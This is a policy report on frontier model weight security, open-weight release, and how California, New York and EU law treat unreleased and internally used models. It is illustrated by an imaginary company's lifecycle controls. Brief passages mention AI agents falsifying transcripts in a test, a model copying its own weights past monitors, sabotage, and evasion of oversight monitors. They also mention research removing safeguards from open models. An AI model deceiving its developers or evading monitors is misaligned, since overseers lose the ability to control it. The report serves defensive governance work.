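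| | Secret theft | Leak posted online | Planned open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model | One state, company or criminal group | Anyone who finds the files | Anyone |
| Who chooses the date | The thief | The leaker | The developer |
| Which version gets out | Whatever the thief can reach, possibly one without safeguards | Whatever the leaker has, possibly one without safeguards | The version that the developer prepared |
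| Testing beforehand | Perhaps unfinished | Perhaps unfinished | As much as the developer decides to do |
| Documentation and licence | Usually neither | Usually neither | Usually both |
| Can defenders use it? | No | Yes, but lawful companies may avoid stolen files | Yes |

A developer that plans to publish a model with strong hacking skills can warn software makers first and give them time to fix vulnerabilities. A leak removes that chance. If a thief keeps the model secret, defenders may not know that they need to prepare, and they can't study the model the attacker is using.

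Secret theft gives the model to fewer people than publication does. A government that mainly fears a rival state may consider theft worse, because the rival gains an ability that nobody else has. A bank that fears thousands of ordinary criminals has more to lose from publication.

Restrictions on a model stop working once its files are in circulation. After LLaMA became available by torrent, for example, Meta's application process no longer kept anybody out. Some people argue that restricting the next model is therefore pointless because it will leak too. But no theft of a frontier model's finished weights has been confirmed, and even a stolen model stays unavailable to everyone else if the thief keeps it private.

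Keeping a model closed would have some benefit even if leaks were frequent. Suppose, pessimistically, that a closed model has a 20% chance of leaking to the public each month, and that an open equivalent will appear after four months. The model has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of staying secret for the whole period, and on average it stays secret for about 2.4 of the four months (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴). Whether that delay justifies the drawbacks of secrecy depends on the danger. A high risk of leaks is also an argument for better security, or for not creating the dangerous ability at all.

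#### Disclosing a risk without disclosing the model

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can disclose test results, internal messages or an account of an incident. Regulators and journalists rarely need the weights to understand such a warning, and whistleblower laws deal mainly with reports of this kind. Someone who posts the weights to prove a point puts the public at risk from the model they are warning about.

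Companies can also separate the two. Anthropic used Claude to find weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms: a weakened version of a standard encryption method and a digital signature scheme called HAWK. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic coordinated the disclosure with HAWK's designers. It also published test problems that others can use to measure the same skill in their own models. Hugging Face published a technical account of the July attack so that other companies could prepare.

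Information about a risk can be dangerous if it includes a working attack. The usual solution is to tell the people who can fix the problem before publishing the details. This works less well with open weights. Mindgard told Moonshot how it had got around Kimi's safeguards and received no reply, but even an immediate fix would not have changed the copies that people already had.

### Options between closed and open

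Staged release is a middle course between keeping a model secret and publishing the weights of its strongest version immediately. The developer publishes weaker versions first and watches what people do with them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. Although OpenAI couldn't have taken back a version after publishing it, it could have cancelled the next one. Staging works best when people's use of the weaker versions shows how they will use the stronger ones, which is unlikely if a dangerous ability appears only in the largest model.

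Vetted access gives a stronger model to selected users. For Mythos 5, Anthropic keeps the weights on servers that it or its partners control, so it can withdraw access. Sending the weights to approved users is much riskier because they can leak, as LLaMA's did after Meta shared them with researchers. Any form of vetting can exclude small companies and independent researchers who lack the right contacts.

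A developer can also publish code or data but withhold the weights. Other people can then check its methods, but they need enough computing power to train a model themselves. For a model like the larger Olmo 3, that means weeks on about a thousand chips, which most people don't have. Training a small model on pathogen data takes little computing power, and the data is the dangerous part, so publishing the data could be worse than publishing a weak model.

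Licences restrict what people may do with weights after downloading them. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A commercial product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Companies can use the model internally without restriction. These terms protect Moonshot's income and do little for public safety. Criminals would ignore a safety clause, but large hosting companies would probably follow it. Few people can run a 1.5-terabyte model themselves, so a licence that required hosting companies to screen for misuse could make a difference.

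*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes that leading companies release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. In exchange, Congress would exempt the companies from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' trade secrets. The proposal concedes that few models may meet all three conditions. An older model whose abilities are already available elsewhere is more likely to meet them, because its marginal risk is lower.

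#### Safeguards that resist tampering

Publishing weights would be much less risky if nobody could remove the safeguards. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tried to prevent removal with a method called TAR. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who retrains the model to restore dangerous knowledge, and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. The safeguards survived many of their tests. Later that year Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat the safeguards.

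Filtering hazardous data out of the training set lasts longer, but Maiwald and colleagues reversed it in a protein model for less than $80. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish should assume that someone will remove the safeguards and judge the model by what it can do without them.

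### Government policy

The American government supports American open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies its plan for the tests. The plan exempts open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua also reports that the plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, that developers submit them voluntarily, and that open-weight models could lose their exemption if their abilities improve sharply.

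The exemption makes sense for weak models, but openness is a poor reason for it. A developer can correct or withdraw a closed model if a problem appears after launch. With an open one, the test before release is the last chance to prevent harm, so a capable open model needs the test more.

The policy still had strong backing at the end of the year. On 24 November a White House official reaffirmed the administration's support (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

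US officials and legislators are more wary of Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported on 18 November that officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The government had not restricted the models themselves. The chairs of two House committees want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models and to give American developers of open models more computing power. Uren finds their report vague about specific security risks but strongly supports investment in an American alternative.

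Two measures before Congress would go further, though neither was law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban a list of Chinese models and anything substantially derived from them, including by fine-tuning or distillation, Zhou reports. To enforce that ban, officials would have to know what a model was derived from, and companies may not have kept good enough records to show it.

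China's leaders promote open models but want to keep some control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and controllability. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims. Earlier that month, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

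On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of several thresholds, including 10²⁶ operations of training compute and 2 trillion parameters. Core technology covers weights, important checkpoints, source code and training methods. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other hosted services, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

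The draft treats open release leniently. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) points out, so the rules would not affect the published version of Kimi K3. New open releases would qualify for automatic licences, which Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in a state-run newspaper, describes as approval upon filing. If the final rules keep that procedure, Chinese companies could go on publishing large models. But they would have to file first, which would let the government start refusing approval later.

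The consultation closed on 15 November, and the controls were still a proposal in early December. One part has been in force since 16 October, requiring companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warns that it is unclear exactly which activities this covers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list licensing weights to foreign users as one of them.

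The European Union's AI Act excuses developers from some documentation if they publish a model's weights, architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that limit use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some purposes, so Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify.

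A developer that signs the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models promises to protect the weights of its systemic-risk models until it publishes or securely deletes them. The promise doesn't cover a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a developer's duty to protect a particular model could end within months of its launch.

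## What the law requires before a model is released

California and the European Union already impose duties on developers of frontier models before release, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The laws mainly require developers to assess risks, protect their models and report to a regulator, and let them decide much of the detail. None of the laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a model or lets staff use it.

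### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold, so the law covers the company from the first checkpoint.

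Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train an equally powerful model and have far fewer duties. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the section on fines covers only large developers.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading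 control. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it.

The framework has to cover ten subjects. Three of them deal specifically with models before release or inside the company:

- the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders or outsiders
- how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally"
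- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company has to describe its approach, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for it. A company could meet this requirement by promising only enough security to stop amateurs. But it must then do what it has described, and the state can sue if it doesn't, so promises that used to be voluntary now have legal force. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also weaken an existing framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

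Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer must publish a report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. The report includes the model's intended uses, and a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments. Giving outside evaluators access to a model does not count as deployment. Supplying Claude Mythos Preview to companies for defensive security work probably did count, although the public could not use it.

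Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The leading developers earn far more, so the publicity would probably hurt them more than the fine.

### A stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

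- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

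Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model and the developer finds out. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell anyone. The theft does not meet the first definition of a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt, and it does not meet the others because there has been no catastrophe and the model has done nothing. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, since it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

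If the thieves use the model to attack a hospital in September and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer learns that its model was used, which may never happen because attackers rarely reveal which model they used. Even in the best case, the state would hear about the theft six months late, and the authorities could have spent those months warning likely targets.

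The definition also treats people and models differently. A model that secretly copied its own weights past the company's monitors might trigger a report even if nobody was hurt, but an employee who copied the same file for a foreign government would not.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. Nobody reported injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so only the definition about deception could apply. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts during a test of hacking, not of deception. But their behaviour would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could dispute that it did.

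A second definition of "critical safety incident", in the law's whistleblower protections, includes weight thefts that cause property damage or loss. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Lawyers could argue about whether a copied file is lost property when the owner still has the original. Either way, this definition helps determine which employees the law protects and does not create a duty to report.

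California could close the gap by requiring developers to report any theft of enough of the weights to run the model, even if it has caused no injury. With this threshold, they would not have to report minor lapses, such as an employee opening the wrong folder.

### Employees who report a danger

Until the law changes, the state is most likely to hear about such a theft from an employee. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An employee who knew about the March theft could report that the company had failed to follow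 its security framework.

The company may not punish these employees or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Each quarter, they must share the reports with directors and officers, except that a director or officer accused in a report does not receive it.

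SB 53's new whistleblower protection does not cover everyone in the company. A researcher who works on something else and happens to discover the theft would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 also does not list journalists among the people an employee may tell, and it does not protect someone who posts the weights online.

### New York's RAISE Act

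Delaney and colleagues call the text of New York's law substantially identical to that of California's. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which compared the two in January 2026, found several differences that matter before release.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework must cover internal use | Yes | Yes |
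| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Registration of developers | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, with renewal every two years |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
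| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Geographic limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

Registration gives New York a list of companies to question, which California doesn't have. The shorter deadline also helps, but only for events that count as incidents. The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted the theft of weights as an incident if it showed an increased risk of serious harm, even before anyone was hurt. If the final definition matches California's, New York has given up the better rule.

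When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both small sums for a frontier developer.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is binding throughout the EU. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission can now demand information, require access to a model, order its recall, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

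The most important duties before release are in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, their developers must:

- assess and reduce systemic risks from the development, marketing or use of the model
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

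Unlike SB 53, this requires good security as well as a description of it, although "adequate" is open to interpretation. The law's introductory notes, called recitals, add some detail. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but they do not create duties by themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends the protection to the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

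#### The two research exemptions

Whether Article 55 protects a model that only staff have used depends on when the act begins to apply to it. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. In Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That limit is aimed at planned trials outside the laboratory, so it may not apply to a test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox but escaped.

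The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a general guide to the AI Act, says the law does not cover research, development and prototyping before release on the market. But in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo, a co-author of the Apollo Research report on internal deployment, finds good arguments against the view that the law covers nothing before launch.

#### The case for covering internal deployment

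The act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software that lets people use it or lets it act. The law applies to a system once somebody puts it into service, and the definition of that term includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". It applies to a model only once the developer places it on the market. Pistillo's most persuasive argument connects the two:

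1. A company builds its unreleased model into a system, such as a coding agent.
2. It gives the agent to staff in the EU, which puts the system into service for the company's own use.
3. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models then apply, including Article 55 if the model has systemic risk.

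The act may also apply when staff in the EU use a system that their company runs elsewhere, or use only its output. For example, if a model running in California designs an experiment and the company's staff in Paris carry it out, the act may apply to the company.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the act would then cover a company's internal use of narrow, weaker AI but not its internal use of the general-purpose models that could do the most harm.

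#### The case against

"Placing on the market" normally suggests that people outside the company can get the product. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 makes an exception for a developer's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

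A company could claim this exception for an agent that writes code for its next model. The claim looks weak if the company will later sell that model, because the agent is then part of making the product. Pistillo also notes that the Commission's guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

The AI Act exempts scientific research, but Recital 25, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the resulting system enters service. The Act does not define either term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes developing a product or improving its manufacture.

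By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt, but a system that finds ways to train commercial models more efficiently would not. The comparison with chemicals has limits, because pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a theoretical discovery may end up in a product years later. OpenAI's July prototype would also be hard to classify, because the company never meant to release it but used it in tests that help decide which safeguards its products need.

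Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) leaves a gap, because it exempts work before internal deployment as well as before release. A thief could steal a checkpoint during pretraining, before anyone uses the model. If the developer later releases the model, its systemic-risk duties also extend back to development, but a regulator would be reviewing compliance after the theft.

Pistillo's reading is the stronger one for models that do real work inside a company, since the act expressly mentions a developer's own use. But he considers the question open, and his argument's crucial step, from system to model, depends on a recital. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by stating when staff use brings an unreleased model under the act.

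#### The Code of Practice and the training-data summary

The EU's Code of Practice shows developers how to comply with the act. Signing it is voluntary, and a company may prove compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it does not have to follow the code's individual security measures, but Article 55 still requires it to provide adequate security.

A company that signs the Code of Practice sets a "Security Goal" and chooses measures to meet it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists measures to protect unreleased weights and to guard against the exploitation of vulnerabilities, unauthorised network access and insider threats. Delaney and colleagues note that the insider threats include models that copy themselves or sabotage the company's work. Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company defines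 what it will accept.

The code handles the March theft much better than SB 53 does. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, even if they never release the model. A company might therefore have to report a stolen model to the EU but not to California.

The act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists this among the duties that still apply to free and open-source models. The developer must use the Commission's template, which covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary is not due until the model reaches the market, and before then an author has no right under the act to find out whether a developer has used her books.

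### One company that uses a model for a year

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three weaknesses that these laws share: unclear scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. An imaginary company, Larch, illustrates them. Larch has annual revenue of $2 billion and offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. In January 2027 it finishes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its staff use the model all year to write code and design experiments for the next one, and no customer ever gets access.

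#### Does the law apply?

The laws in California and New York clearly cover Larch. Both states expect Larch to review its risk assessments as part of a decision to use the model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. If 30 researchers use the model in January and 3,000 employees use it by June, Larch has to decide when the use became extensive. Neither state requires Larch to publish a report on the model, because Larch never offers it to a third party.

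On Pistillo's reading, Larch brings the model under the EU's AI Act by giving its Dublin staff a coding agent based on it. The act would probably not apply if Larch kept both the agent and its output out of the EU.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill in the US Senate, would cover Larch differently. It would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme, but it would prohibit only deployment that breaks the rules, and it defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that the bill would have no way to enforce its requirements on a model kept inside the company.

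#### Does the assessment stay up to date?

Larch moves the model from experiment to everyday use gradually, with no single date for the change. It assesses the model in January. In February it trains the model on the company's own code, which makes the model better at navigating internal systems. In April it connects the model to other AI systems, and by the summer five versions are doing different jobs.

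California and New York would normally receive four summaries during the year. Between summaries, Larch's own framework determines which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. The EU's code is more specific about which changes may require an updated report, and its examples include new tools and more computing power for running the model. But an update is required only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe the changes undermine its earlier justification. If Larch looks at each change separately, it can honestly conclude that none of them undermines it.

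The quarterly summaries limit how out of date an assessment can get, but they are much less useful if Larch repeats its January conclusions without testing the new versions.

#### What can regulators find out?

Larch's model has no outside users who could report its faults. New York's register lists the company but not the model. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check the summaries.

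The paper argues that EU regulators have a similar problem, since the code requires a detailed Model Report only when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's procedures. But the paper also accepts Pistillo's argument that most internal models count as placed on the market once they are part of a working system. If that is right, Larch should owe the Commission a Model Report too. The information gap in Europe may therefore be smaller than the paper suggests, and its size depends on the same unsettled legal question.

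Regulators could still learn of a problem through a serious incident or a whistleblower, but only if something goes wrong and somebody at Larch recognises it. Otherwise, they will have only what Larch chooses to write about itself that year.

#### What would help

One remedy the paper discusses is a law that applies whenever a system does important work, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with fewer safeguards, whatever the company calls the project. Companies could also log every modification for inspectors to examine, and regulators could receive the test results behind each summary. American nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site with direct access to monitoring data.

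For Larch, the logs and test results would make the most difference, because officials could see how the model had changed and check whether the summaries were accurate. The paper also mentions banning a company from releasing models until it complies internally, but that would have little immediate effect on Larch, which has no plans to release this model. Fines that rise with revenue would work better, since $1 million is only 0.05% of what Larch earns in a year.

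### One risk report for three sets of rules

Larch would have to report on the same model to California, New York and possibly the EU. Delaney and colleagues designed their template so that one report could serve all three. The template covers two threats: models that misbehave on their own, and employees who misuse, steal or sabotage models. For each threat, the company presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

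Evidence that a model has the means to misbehave includes its scores on programming and AI research tests, and the share of real tasks it can complete in the company's own code. Evidence of motive comes partly from "honeypot" experiments, which give the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on whether monitors still catch misbehavior when testers try to defeat them. The company combines this evidence into a safety case for using the model internally.

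Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, arguments based on a lack of means will fail first. A company should therefore have evidence on all three points, so that its case still holds when one argument fails.

| Part of the report | Use in California and New York | Use under the EU's code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case for internal use | Assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Justifies accepting the systemic risks |
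| Tests of the model's ability to automate AI research | Supports the risk assessment | Covers a source of systemic risk named in the code |
| Description of the model's work inside the company | Helps to show whether internal use is "extensive" | Describes the model's role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models |
| Monitoring and security measures | Shows how the company applies its framework | Describes the security measures in place |
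| Confidential annex on insiders | Covers the protection of weights from internal parties | Covers the required protection against insiders |

The template also sets out which systems to report on and when. A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. If a change undermines the existing safety case, the company has 14 days to update that safety case. Otherwise, the company reports every three months.

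Larch would write a full report when staff began using the model in January. If training on internal code in February made the model better at avoiding monitors, Larch would send a targeted update within 14 days. Larch could leave a repaired tool for the quarterly report. A helpful-only version in the summer would need a new assessment because it would lack the safeguards that the January safety case relied on.

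A company would still have to do some separate work for the three regimes. California's law applies above a fixed amount of computing power, so Larch would have to send at least a brief report even on a model no riskier than its public ones. The code may allow lighter reporting in that case. The template also goes further than the law requires, particularly on insiders. It recommends that companies present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. This would help a regulator who cannot inspect the model, though the regulator would still have to trust the company's data.

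The template covers outside hackers only when they work with an insider, on the grounds that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. A company that used it without additions would tell regulators little about its defences against the foreign intelligence service in the March example, and SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft either. A section on outside attackers would therefore be a sensible addition.

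### Federal rules and voluntary promises

The US government has also tried to control where weights may go. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. For the first time, it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and made exceptions for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries.

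Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was narrower and named only two models. Such an order can take effect quickly, but other developers cannot tell in advance whether their models will need a licence.

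Export controls also do little against theft, because they restrict who a company may send its weights to, and a thief will ignore the licence requirement. Criminal law can punish a thief, as it did Linwei Ding, but it does not require the victim to warn anyone.

A federal law could replace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. It also lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Congress would have to override it or a court would have to strike it down.

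A single national law would save companies from reporting to several states, but if it covered only public releases, it could remove the duties on internal use that California and New York have created. The Senate bill illustrates this risk because its main prohibition begins when a model leaves the developer.

In September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor with good access could still learn much more about an internal model than a state official can from a quarterly summary. The companies could make these promises enforceable by writing them into the frameworks they publish under SB 53, since California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

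## Applying controls from data collection to deletion

To check a developer's promises, an auditor or state official first has to know what the developer holds. A company that guards its main weights file well can still lose an old, forgotten checkpoint. To prevent that, it has to combine its separate controls on data, weights and testing into one system that covers each asset from the day the company acquires or creates it until it deletes the last copy.

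### The parts of the system

The company first needs an inventory of every dataset, checkpoint, finished model, variant and unpublished method that it holds or has lent to others. Each entry needs a named person as its owner, who answers questions about the asset and hands that role to someone else before leaving the company.

Each asset is then classified by the harm that could follow if it leaked or somebody misused it. The classification determines who may use, copy or change the asset, and a log records what those people do with it. Before the asset moves to a new use, such as from training to everyday work by staff, somebody with no stake in going ahead reviews the evidence and can refuse the move.

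A company could manage with four classes:

| Class | Harm if the asset leaks or someone misuses it | Who may handle the files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | All staff |
| 2 | Losses for the company, or for people whose details the asset contains | Teams that need it |
| 3 | Serious harm to many outsiders, for example through cyberattacks | Named people; two must approve any new copy |
| 4 | Possible mass casualties | A few named people, on computers with no outside connection |

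Querying a model through an interface is a separate permission, which can be given to many more people. A model's class should reflect what it can do without its refusals, because a thief can easily remove them. The inventory belongs in class 3 because a thief could use it to find everything.

Logs have to last longer than a theft can go unnoticed. Google found Linwei Ding's uploads 19 months after the first one, so logs kept for only a year would no longer have covered the first seven months.

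### One model at seven points

Suppose Larch, the imaginary company from the previous section, builds a second model, Rowan, which it hopes to sell. Rowan has 1 trillion weights, which take up 2 terabytes. Before training, Larch forecasts that Rowan will belong in class 3.

| Point | What Larch records | Who approves | Evidence needed | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Source, licence, hash and class of each dataset | Head of data, with a biosecurity specialist for biological data | Proof of the licence, checks for personal and hazardous content | An unknown source, or a filter that fails its test |
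| First checkpoint | Hash, signature, storage location, datasets used | Head of security | Forecast of the model's abilities, a test of the storage | A signature that does not match, or an unexplained copy |
| Variant without safeguards | Purpose, named users, end date | Heads of safety and security | Reasons why the ordinary version will not do | No end date, or no monitoring |
| Internal use | Number of users, tools, permissions | A committee outside the research team | Tests of abilities and behaviour, a safety case | A failed test, or monitors that miss staged misbehaviour |
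| Outside testing | What each tester can reach, and until when | Head of security | A check of the tester's network, a contract covering incidents | An open route to the internet |
| Release decision | Hash of the tested version, the decision and any dissent | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Results from inside and outside testers | An unanswered objection, or a version that nobody tested |
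| Retirement | Every copy, every derived model, whatever Larch keeps | The model's owner and the head of security | A search of the network, written replies from suppliers | A copy that nobody can account for |

At data intake, Larch turns down a collection of laboratory protocols because the supplier can't say where it came from. The data team then tests its filter by planting 100 documents of the kinds it should remove. The filter misses 12, so training has to wait. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar check for auditors, who would confirm that filters caught known categories of harmful content. Larch does accept a dataset on how viruses spread, for vaccine research, but puts it in class 4 and stores it separately.

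Pretraining takes 60 days, and the software saves a checkpoint every four hours, for a total of 360 checkpoints and 720 terabytes. That is far too many checkpoints to approve individually, so the head of security approves the whole run on condition that the software deletes all but the latest three checkpoints and one from each week.

The software signs each checkpoint when saving it and verifies the signature before restarting from that checkpoint after a crash. This guards against a kind of sabotage that Mihai Maruseac, who leads work on AI at the Open Source Security Foundation, describes in the foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026). Interns tampered with a checkpoint belonging to other interns, whose training job then restarted from the damaged copy. The signature helps only if the saboteur can't use the signing key.

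Testers next ask for a version of Rowan that doesn't refuse requests. The heads of safety and security let 12 named people use it for 60 days, after which access ends unless both heads renew it. They deny access to a product engineer who wants it only because refusals slow him down. The end date matters because people tend to forget a model once the project it was for ends.

Internal use begins with 50 employees, who can let Rowan read the company's code but not change it. More users, wider permissions or further training all need a new decision. When researchers ask to extend access to 1,000 people, the committee arranges 20 staged attempts at misbehaviour. The monitors catch 14, but Larch had decided in advance that they must catch at least 18, so the other employees have to wait.

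Outside testers use Rowan through an interface, and Larch keeps the weights. The first session starts a day late because a check finds that one of the testing firm's machines has internet access, the same mistake that led to Anthropic's incidents.

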